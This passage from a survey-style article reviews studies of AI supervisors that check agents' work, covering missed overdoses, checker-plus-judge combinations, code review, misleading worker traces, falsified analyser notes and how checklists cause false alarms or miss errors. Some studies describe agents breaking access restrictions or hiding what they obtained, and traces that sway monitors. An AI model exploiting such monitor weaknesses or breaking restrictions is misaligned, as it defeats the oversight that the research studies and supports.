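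The most dangerous errors that supervisors missed in Ghafouri's study were medication overdoses. Five supervisors flagged all nine tenfold overdoses, while MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four.

The supervisor's instructions mattered less than the evidence it saw. Ghafouri tried an overall question, an instruction to check each step, and a clinical safety checklist. With the same evidence, the choice changed discrimination by at most 0.10. Instructions had a larger effect in Mohammadi's experiment. On errors that left the reply unchanged, Qwen2.5 14B's discrimination was a perfect 1.00 when it saw every step and was told to check each one. With the same evidence, it fell to 0.69 when the model was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The model still flagged every refund that the worker had issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount,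 but it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the worker had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Ghafouri's instructions were all about the safety or correctness of the run, which may be why switching between them changed so little.

The strongest supervisor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, would be 25% if 1% of runs were faulty and 63% if 5% were. Another supervisor, gpt-oss 120B, caught more errors (96%) but also flagged 14% of correct runs, so only about 6% of its flags would be right at the 1% error rate and 27% at the 5% rate. If a supervisor saw only the final answer, its flag would barely change the probability that the run was faulty.

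These results all come from short tasks on a single simulated server, which acknowledged orders without saving them. Each faulty run contained only one planted error, but a real agent that goes wrong may make several.

### Combining a rule-based checker with supervisors

The rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted errors and the majority of supervisors caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The checker had no rule for wrong codes and missed most wrong units, both of which the supervisors recognised easily. The supervisors were worse at noticing orders that contradicted a lab result or that the agent had never placed, but the checker caught all of these. Together they caught every error in seven of the eight types, and the dozen or so errors they both missed were all misreported values.

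The study doesn't show how many false alarms this combination would raise. Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because the checker had passed them, so the checker had no chance to raise a false alarm on them. Rules that raise no false alarms on selected runs may still raise them on others. Mohammadi wrote an additional rule that required tool calls in a set order. It caught all 50 errors of the type it was meant for and flagged none of the scripted correct runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that had passed the other rules. Some of those agents may have departed from the procedure, but a business that acted on every flag would have stopped more than half of those 47 runs.

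The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of planted errors, more than the checker did, but it accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab check. It also relies on reference answers, which nobody has for new cases. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent correctly decided that no order was necessary, but didn't look up the lab result that would justify the decision. In *BABA-Bench*, where the tasks are longer and have more rules, 28% of successful runs had a violation.

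*ScopeBench* (2026) shows the limits of a checker that examines only what an agent delivers. The agents had to retrieve a secret value without using forbidden hosts, identities or endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests). The checker and a judging model together identified 558 runs with violations, and the checker missed 331 of them. In 285 of the missed runs, the agent violated the restrictions without obtaining the secret, for instance because the forbidden host blocked its request. In the other 46, it obtained the secret but left it out of what it delivered. Searching each run's records for the secret would find only those 46. The count of 331 depends on the judging model being right.

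### More context for code reviewers

A supervisor may not use all the evidence it has access to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs that people had found in real software and tested whether review agents could find them in the code changes that had introduced them. The agents could open any file in the project, but their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, the list of changed lines. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects in its first five comments.

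The agents did considerably worse on two large industrial code collections than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the industrial bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains 20% of the gap in performance. The agents seldom ran code, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its turns. A prompt that encouraged exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and increased the cost by only a tenth.

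Supplying the context in advance has had mixed results. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models a summary and a diff, either alone or with information about the surrounding code and its tests. Every model scored lower with the added information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.19 to 0.12 out of 1. The fuller version was only about a quarter longer, so length alone is unlikely to be the reason, and Kumar suggests that models have trouble staying focused on the changed lines. The test covered 100 code changes and older models, and the score also penalizes invented or redundant comments, so it does not measure error detection alone.

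The relevance of the extra code a supervisor sees may matter more than the amount. *AACR-Bench* (2026) analyses reviews in which a search program chose extra code for the models by matching words. Much of that code had little to do with the problem under review, so the models reliably caught only errors visible in the diff itself, such as spelling and style errors.

Relevant evidence can also add little if it does not address the point in doubt. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed short programs with and without the results of running the examples in the task description. Seeing the results reduced the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points and the share of buggy programs the models accepted by 0.5 points. Many disputes were about inputs the examples did not include, such as negative numbers or very large integers.

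### The worker's account of its own work

Worker models often give an answer with a description of how they reached it, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a procedural trace. The trace may not match what the model did, and a common worry is that a thorough-sounding trace will persuade a supervisor to accept a bad answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 19 restaurant recommendations and five supervisors. In each task, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria. The supervisor sees the candidates, excerpts from real reviews, and a recommendation that is either correct or violates one criterion. The review that exposes the violation is always among the excerpts. Only the trace varied:

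- no trace
- a four-step summary
- a walk through every criterion
- the same walk, plus a claim to have double-checked one criterion, which is the violated one if the recommendation is wrong

Supervisors caught more than 99% of errors with every length of trace and with none. But when the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that supervisors rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with either of the two longest traces. The increase differed greatly between models. Qwen3-Next 80B's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%.

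In about 60% of these false alarms, the supervisor's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each excerpt with the restaurant's name eliminated this objection and reduced Qwen3-Next 80B's false alarm rate with the longest trace from 96% to 65%. Even with the labels, longer traces increased the false alarm rate for three of the five supervisors. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 5% to 30%. Some supervisors rejected a correct recommendation because no review confirmed one of the criteria.

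The supervisor's confidence does not always help filter out these false alarms. Qwen3-Next 80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that if half of all outputs are wrong and the excerpts have no labels, a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the same rates produce about 285 additional false alarms for each additional error caught, which raises the threshold to about 285 times as much harm.

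More evidence sharply reduced false alarms in Ghafouri's study, but here a longer trace increased them, probably because record responses let a supervisor confirm a claim, while a trace adds more claims to confirm. Chen and colleagues always supplied the review that exposed the error, so their experiment doesn't show whether a trace would hide an error that is harder to see. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes failures of that kind. In one, a judging model based on GPT-4o accepted a failed web task after reading the agent's mistaken reasoning, and repeated in its own explanation that the agent had applied a filter successfully. These are individual cases with an older model, so they don't establish how often this happens.

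The worker's reasoning, the text it writes while it decides what to do, also has mixed effects. In Ghafouri's study, adding it brought no overall benefit and reduced discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. But when Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three models to identify the faulty step in text-game runs, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors in these runs were planted, and the reasoning contained strong clues to where they were. A simple word-counting classifier that read each step's reasoning without seeing the task or any other step picked the right step in all 311 runs. The reasoning may contain fewer clues when a worker makes a mistake by itself.

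Seeing the worker's reasoning may be more useful when the worker is misbehaving on purpose. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read a model's reasoning could far outperform monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

### Reports from other tools

Some supervisors also receive reports from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such a report is wrong. They took pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and wrote an analyser that lists the checks protecting each risky operation. They then falsified some of its notes, either giving a false assurance that a missing check was present or raising a false alarm that the check in the repaired function was missing. Models could refute both kinds of false note by reading the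 code. For instance, one false assurance described line 12 as checking a value, when that line only returned an error code.

True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points in the two models that Liu and Gao tested for this. False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points in deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven models tested later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. In deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check and found it.

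The models could refute most of the false assurances but often did not try. While auditing code, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the alarms and 76% of the assurances. Difficulty may still explain part of the difference, since refuting an alarm only requires finding a check in the code, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that there is none. The traces in Chen and colleagues' experiment may not have hidden errors because the supervisor also had a review that contradicted the false claim.

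Telling the auditing model to treat assurances as unverified initially raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on a fresh set of functions detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Verifying every claim in a separate call before the audit worked better, though it doubles the number of calls to the model. On 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained only 6 points, which could also be chance. In an earlier comparison, verification helped more when the auditor saw the refuted claims marked as contradicted by the code than when Liu and Gao removed them.

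## How a list of error categories decides what is flagged

Even a supervisor with all the relevant evidence needs a definition of an error. If its only instruction is to say whether a report is good, it has to supply its own. A checklist provides one in advance by replacing the broad question with several narrow ones. Many papers call such a list a rubric, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on rubrics.

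### From a vague aim to a checklist

To build a checklist, someone chooses the categories of error that matter and writes yes/no checks for each. The supervisor answers every check, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this method on reports about cloud security. In one test case, a storage account lets anyone on the internet read a folder of payroll files and keeps no log of who does. A second account holds a website's files, which are meant to be public. A third holds private backups. A report on this system could miss a weakness, invent one, attribute one to the wrong account or exaggerate its consequences. Six checks cover these categories of error. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered them for one correct report and two faulty ones.

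| Does the report... | Correct report | Omits the missing log | Names the wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. identify the public payroll folder? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. place it on the right account? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. avoid inventing exposed files? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. treat the public website files as intended? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. avoid attacks that the records do not support? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
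| 6. say that the account keeps no log? | Yes | No | Yes |

If every answer has to be Yes, the supervisor flags both faulty reports, and the failed checks show a reader where to look.

Check 4 is ambiguous because a report may not mention the website files. Two faulty reports left them out, and Sonnet answered No for the one that named the wrong account but Yes for the other. Some checks are impossible to answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected published checks written by people and discarded about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement to use the most up-to-date information with no date given. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lets the supervisor answer "cannot assess" when an output doesn't contain enough information.

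### Rules for combining the answers

When an output must pass every check, small error rates add up, as they do when a supervisor checks a long solution step by step. If each of *n* checks wrongly fails a share *e* of correct outputs, independently of the others, a correct output passes them all with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. With ten checks and an error rate of 5% for each, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass.

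A more lenient rule allows one No. The probability of passing then rises to (1 − *e*)*ⁿ* + *ne*(1 − *e*)*ⁿ*⁻¹.

| Checks | Correct outputs each check wrongly fails | Correct outputs passed, all must pass | Correct outputs passed, at most one No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 25 | 5% | 28% | 64% |
| 25 | 2% | 60% | 91% |

If ten checks each fail 5% of correct outputs, 95% of correct outputs pass all ten when the checks fail the same ones, but only 50% do when each check fails different ones. In twelve versions of the security checklists, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate to within 2 percentage points, so treating the checks as independent was a good approximation.

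The lenient rule raised the share of correct security reports that passed a poor checklist, which a model had written, from 5.6% to 69.4%. But it can also let through errors that only one check covers. With the six checks above, Sonnet flagged five of the six faulty reports on the storage system, but four of those five had failed exactly one check, so the lenient rule would have passed them. The rule is safer when several checks cover each serious error.

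Another option is a weighted score, which is the total weight of the checks an output meets divided by the total weight of all the checks. If check 1 has a weight of 3 and the others 1 each, the report that omits the missing log scores 7/8 and the one that names the wrong account scores 2/8. Whoever runs the system chooses the cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which subtract points for specific faults, and allow unanswerable checks to be left out of the calculation. An output can score high despite a serious failure, so a weighted score is a poor fit for conditions that an output must meet.

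### Changing the checks and changing the supervisor

A supervisor may flag too much because it is too strict or because its checklist is too strict. To separate these explanations, Asgari and colleagues built twelve synthetic cloud systems, each with two planted weaknesses. They wrote two correct and four faulty reports for each system, 72 in all. They then varied the checks, the format of the checks, and the supervisor model. The table shows the share of correct reports that Sonnet passed.

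| Format | 6 hand-written checks | 12 model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 96% | 4% |
| One paragraph, read as a whole | 98% | 4% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 96% | 8% |

All six combinations flagged every faulty report. Replacing Sonnet with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 changed little. Correct reports passed the hand-written checklist 96% to 100% of the time and the model-written one 0% to 4% of the time. The model-written checks failed correct reports mostly because they required content that was not part of the task. In the storage case, one check required the report to recommend closing the payroll folder to the public.

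The comparison between human and model authors is unfair because the person who wrote the six checks also knew which weaknesses were planted and what a correct report would contain, while the model was given only a description of each system. A company might also reasonably want its security reports to recommend fixes. Still, the experiment shows that an unintended requirement can make a supervisor reject almost everything, and that using a different supervisor won't necessarily solve the problem.

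Without a checklist, the supervisors were too lenient. When Asgari and colleagues asked only whether each report was correct, all three supervisors passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83% of them, and Opus passed 75%. The instruction didn't tell them to check whether reports were complete.

The choice of supervisor mattered much more when the supervisors used a general scale, because they differed in how readily they gave the top score. They rated each report from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. When a report needed a 5 on all three to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

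Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. The supervisor decides whether a summary is consistent with a conversation in SummEdits, and whether an answer or summary is faithful to its source in RAGTruth. Sonnet used general checklists that a model had written, and a text had to pass every check.

| Checks | SummEdits: correct passed | SummEdits: faulty flagged | RAGTruth: correct passed | RAGTruth: faulty flagged |
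|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten almost halved the share of correct outputs that passed but caught only slightly more errors. One check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. One answer said that the software company Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The answer failed two checks, even though this was the point of the source passages. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph, it passed 75% of the faithful outputs, probably because one borderline inference no longer decided the verdict.

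Ghafouri's clinical safety checklist, by contrast, had little effect, perhaps because it contained few requirements that correct runs failed to meet.

### Giving each check its share of the credit

Several checks may fail the same faulty output, so counting how often each check fails an output does not show which checks are useful. Asgari and colleagues give each of the *F* checks that fail an output a share of 1/*F*, and the other checks get nothing. The share counts as credit if the output is faulty and as blame if it is correct.

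The formula is a special case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If the checks are added to the list one at a time in random order, the supervisor starts to flag the output when the list first includes one of the *F* checks that the output fails. Each of these checks is equally likely to come first, so each triggers the flag in 1/*F* of the possible orders.

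In the storage case, Sonnet flagged five faulty reports using the hand-written checklist:

- One report omitted the missing log and failed only check 6, which gets 1.
- Two reports invented exposed files and failed only check 3, which gets 2.
- One report exaggerated the danger and failed only check 5, which gets 1.
- One report named the wrong account and failed checks 1 to 4, which get 1/4 each.

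Check 3 therefore has a credit of 2.25, checks 5 and 6 have 1 each, and checks 1, 2 and 4 have 0.25 each. The total is 5, the number of faulty reports flagged. All the correct reports passed, so no check has any blame. Deleting check 3, 5 or 6 would let a faulty report through, because each is the only check that fails at least one of the faulty reports.

A check's credit measures only how it performed on the errors in the test set, so a useful check can have low credit. Check 1, which covers the payroll folder, is arguably the most important on the list, but it has low credit because none of the test reports left the folder out. Credit has to be recalculated whenever the list changes.

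### How models changed their own checklists

When a model reviews its own checklist for gaps and ambiguities, it can add requirements that correct reports fail. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models do this for four rounds, on a larger set of 108 reports. With the hand-written checklist, 97% of correct reports passed. After the revisions, 6% passed in one run with Opus and 11% in another, 6% with Haiku, and 64% with Sonnet. The revisions mostly added requirements for advice on how to fix the problems. In the storage case, every correct report failed three of the checks on Opus's list, including one that required a mention of minor gaps such as missing locks against accidental deletion.

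A second starting point, a model-written checklist, passed only 6% of correct reports. Opus revised it once after seeing 36 reports, each with a pass or fail label and the supervisor's answers. The new version passed about 80% of correct reports and still caught the errors the old one had caught. Opus had learned from the labels that advice was optional. It had also added an open-ended check for any other real weakness in the system, which could catch omissions that no other check covered.

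Further review without labels weakened this open-ended check. Opus deleted it for nearly every system and once called it "vague". Sonnet turned it into a closed list of expected items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the check. The detection rate for unanticipated omissions fell from 100% to between 8% and 67%, although only twelve reports had such omissions.

On RAGTruth, self-review similarly undid most of the gain from labels. Labels raised the share of faithful outputs that passed from 43% to 71%, but one round of self-review lowered it to 46%. Opus had removed an exemption for errors in minor details, although the human annotators had tolerated such errors.

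When Opus tested its own checklist, it did not discover that the checklist was too strict. It wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the supervisor gave that verdict on at least 71 of them in every round. But the checklist passed only 6% of the real correct reports, because Opus had written its test reports to the same standard as its checks.

The safeguard that worked best combined two rules. The first prevented the model from changing or deleting any check that came from a person or from labelled examples. The second used the credit formula to block the deletion of any check that was the only one to catch some faulty report, and to block new checks that failed any correct report in the labelled set. In nine of ten series of revisions to the security checklists, the two rules together kept performance within 5 points of the starting level. On SummEdits, they recovered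 only about half of the loss.

A simpler safeguard was to test each revised checklist on labelled reports and reject the whole revision if results got worse. This also preserved nine of the ten starting checklists, but it accepted one revision that had no effect on the labelled reports and reduced the share of correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71%. Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks did no harm on the security reports but may have done a little on SummEdits. In most of these cases, the safeguards only preserved the original quality, as leaving the checklist alone would have done. All the models came from one company, so other models may change their checklists differently.

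### Applying a checklist to long agent work

Even a good checklist needs a supervisor that answers it correctly. Peng and colleagues tested this with 2,458 checks on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and records of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its check. They agreed 90% of the time and resolved their disagreements by going back to the evidence.

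Eighteen models then answered the checks one at a time. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on checks the output met and its accuracy on checks the output failed. The best model on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best on coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human groups averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding records. The best models were about as accurate as a trained person, although accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

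If a supervisor correctly passed 89.4% of the checks that a coding agent had met, and its errors were independent, a flawless run would pass all ten checks in a ten-check review only about a third of the time.

Some mistakes came from accepting partial evidence. One check required a coding agent to combine similar software tests, and GPT-5.4 passed a run in which the agent had combined only some of the repetitive tests. In other cases, the supervisor added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a suitable filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly say the filter was necessary. A supervisor can also replace a rule on the list with a different one. One check required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

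Supervisors can also mistake a description of an action for the action itself. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model reviewed the points a supervisor had awarded to agents and found 143 judgements that the records did not support. In many of these, the supervisor had taken plausible text as evidence that the agent had completed a step.

Answering several checks in one call saves money but can greatly reduce accuracy on long records. When Peng and colleagues put four checks about a coding record in one call, all six models they tested got worse, most by more than 15 points. The effect on research reports was small. Asgari and colleagues also found little effect on their much shorter security reports, where changing the length of the checklist changed about 2% to 3.5% of answers, roughly as many as rerunning the same checklist did.

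Repeating a check and taking the majority answer helps only when the supervisor usually gets that check right. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B answer each check on coding records nine times. It was usually wrong on about 20% of the checks, so the majority vote was wrong on all of those.

Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 answered each check on a code change five times. Its answers varied on only 2% of the checks written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3 32B. This is good evidence that the checks were clear, but GPT-5 could still have given the same wrong answer each time.

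Supervisors from different companies can disagree much more than the three Claude models did. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same expert-written checklists to research reports. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the checks. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini was also more lenient, giving OpenAI's research system a weighted score of 0.77 where Claude gave it 0.62. Changing the supervisor may therefore have had little effect in the security experiment because the models came from the same family, or because the checks were clear.

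A supervisor may also respond to the wording of a check more than to the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, with some success, to predict supervisors' verdicts from the text of the checklist alone. That could just mean that some checks are harder to meet than others. More worryingly, supervisors often failed to change their answer when the researchers reversed the meaning of the output or the check.

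### Human-written and model-written checklists

The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues concludes that model-written checklists have systematic faults and can be worse than no checklist. This conclusion relies largely on two experiments, and the original papers report more mixed results.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, gave supervisors 1,147 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. People had already made the same choice for every pair, and a supervisor choosing at random would match them half the time. Experts wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction alone.

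| Supervisor | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human-written checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven supervisors, checklists written by humans were 22 to 28 points better than those the models wrote. Five methods of generating checklists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the checks they produced matched no human criterion. In one example, a user asked for a program that would convert every database query from one language to another. Under the human checklist, the answer had to acknowledge that this was impossible. The model wrote its checklist as if it were possible and included questions about particular software libraries, so the supervisor chose a misleading answer over an honest one.

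Generating more checks did not help. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with only two human-written checks per task, but at most about 58% of the time with its own lists. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs of answers, including many where the worse answer was longer or looked more polished, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

The supervisor still made mistakes when it used checklists written by humans. In one case, it noted that an answer lacked the complete code the checklist required, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

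The survey's claim that a checklist can do harm comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). On 350 difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a checklist and 42.9% with one it had written from the task alone. The survey does not mention that accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o was given sample answers before writing the checklist.

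Llama 3.1 405B was slightly less accurate with such a checklist than without one, and so was GPT-4o on a second, larger dataset. Shen and colleagues therefore refined the lists. Their program split any check that more than two of eight sample answers met, and removed duplicates and checks that favoured a weaker model's answers. It also gave less weight to checks that tended to agree with each other. The refined lists raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult pairs to 73.3%, and on both datasets, both models were more accurate with them than with no checklist.

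*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) nearly closed the gap between model-written and human checklists on Zhang and colleagues' test. It selects model-written checks by how well they separate the better answer from the worse in difficult pairs. The resulting checklists came within 0.3 points of the human ones overall but were still weaker on safety, where human checklists better captured when a model should refuse.

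Model-written checklists sometimes outperform human-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of checklist for long research answers by how well their scores matched human preferences. Existing human-written checklists won 28% of their comparisons, ordinary model-written ones won 40%, and the paper's own checklists, which focused on the content an answer should contain, won 70%. The author's knowledge of the task may therefore matter more than whether the author is a person. Labelled examples likewise enabled a model to repair most of a bad checklist in the security experiment.

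Model-written checklists also tend to be longer than expert-written ones. *Rubricon* (2026) compares several methods on four datasets, and most methods produced more checks than the experts on at least three of the four. On one dataset, the experts averaged 7 checks and Rubricon's own method averaged 25. The longer lists would probably produce more false flags if every check had to pass.

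## Errors the list does not name

Even a long checklist covers only the errors its author thought of. A supervisor can answer every check correctly and still pass an output with a dangerous mistake that none of the checks covers. The mistake can also be an omission, which is even harder to notice.

### Planted errors in medical answers

Some medical benchmarks come with a detailed checklist for each question, which can be used to measure how much a good checklist misses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to such questions and compared the checklist scores before and after.

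The list has 13 types of error that earlier studies had documented in models' medical answers, and clinicians helped revise it. It includes wrong diagnoses, wrong doses, treatments that are unsafe for the patient (missed contraindications), invented studies, and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care (under-triage). It also includes wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect potassium level at which someone should go to hospital.

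OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models decided which types of error each answer could plausibly contain. Where both agreed, a third model edited one error into the answer without reference to the checklist. A program rejected edits that changed too much, such as a wrong-dose edit that altered more than six tokens of the original. Another model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment and that the text still read naturally.

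Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one case, the edited answer recommended a painkiller "like aspirin" for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers said this could harm the child. Reviewers agreed less about invented evidence. One faulty answer supported a correct figure about hair transplants with an invented registry of 15,000 cases. One reviewer thought this would not affect treatment, while the other thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

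A supervisor model then scored each original and its faulty twin separately, using the benchmark's own checklist.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty answer scored higher | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.60 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.54 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.52 |

Paired discrimination here is the probability that the faulty answer scores lower than its twin, counting a tie as half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and 1 is perfect. HealthBench's 0.60 would be 0.20 on the earlier scale, where random scoring would give 0.

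Nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors, but each faulty version had the planted error on top of any existing ones. Some of the cases where the faulty version scored higher were noise. When the same supervisor graded the HealthBench answers again on another day, the result changed for 13% of the pairs, where the possible results were a higher score for the original, a higher score for the faulty version, or a tie. Newer supervisors did only slightly better. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66, and Gemini gave both answers the same score in about half of the pairs.

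HealthBench Professional has about two checks per question and HealthBench about eleven, which probably explains some of the difference in ties. But extra checks help only if they concern the error. On HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 checks, the original won 88% of untied pairs. On questions with 16 to 31 checks, ties were rarer, but the original won only 68% of untied pairs, and paired discrimination was about the same in both groups.

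### Checks that name a fact

Three models labelled the question-specific checks, and by their labels, 66% of the planted errors in HealthBench changed content that no such check covered. The gaps were largest for errors involving numbers and invented evidence. The last column of the table gives results for an extra set of checks, one for each type of error, that Farrow and colleagues added later.

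| Planted error | Reviews in which it could change diagnosis or management | Errors with no relevant specific check | Original scored higher | Flagged by a check for that error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 73% | 44% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 61% | 62% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 57% | 57% |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 34% | 2% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 20% | 31% |
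| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 16% | 17% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 19% | 91% |

Every reviewer considered the wrong doses and thresholds serious, yet these errors seldom lowered the score. A physician writing a checklist for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should mention emergency care, but would find it much harder to foresee every wrong number the answer might contain.

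A separate experiment shows why naming facts matters. MedHallu is a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Farrow and colleagues had three supervisors score 490 of these answer pairs using different checklists. One checklist had the same 12 general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer is medically accurate. The most specific checklists were written by models for each question and averaged 29 criteria, most of them naming facts. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, one such criterion is whether the answer mentions an autoimmune attack on the cells that produce insulin.

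The specific lists helped Qwen3 14B, the weakest supervisor, the most. Its paired discrimination rose from 0.58 to 0.79, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.79 to 0.83. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3 scored 0.74 with the specific lists but only 0.40 with the general list, which means it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the general list on easy pairs, presumably because it already had the relevant facts.

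About 79% of the criteria in the specific lists were about particular medical facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed these, discrimination on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Both answers in a pair tend to be clear, relevant and well organised, so they often got the same marks on the remaining criteria.

The models that wrote these lists had the research abstract on which the correct answer was based, which would be unusual in practice. The experiment therefore resembles giving the supervisor a reliable source more than giving it a list written by someone who did not know the answer.

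### Checks for types of error, and looking claims up

If nobody can list every fact in advance, a checklist could name types of error instead. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 types into a check, and the last column of the table gives the detection rates. Twelve of the checks flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers. The exception, a check for failing to ask for necessary information, flagged about 45%.

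The 91% detection rate for invented evidence is misleading. In 30 faulty answers, Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024, and the supervisor, GPT-4.1, still flagged 29. It dismissed one real study on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also flagged 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024. The check therefore responded much more to whether an answer cited a particular study than to whether that study existed. The original answers may have gone unflagged only because few of them cited a particular study.

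A supervisor can look up evidence instead of relying on what it learned in training. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original answer and the faulty one had received the same score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, searched Google for each claim and judged whether the results supported it. The test did not cover omissions, because a missing statement gives the supervisor no claim to search for.

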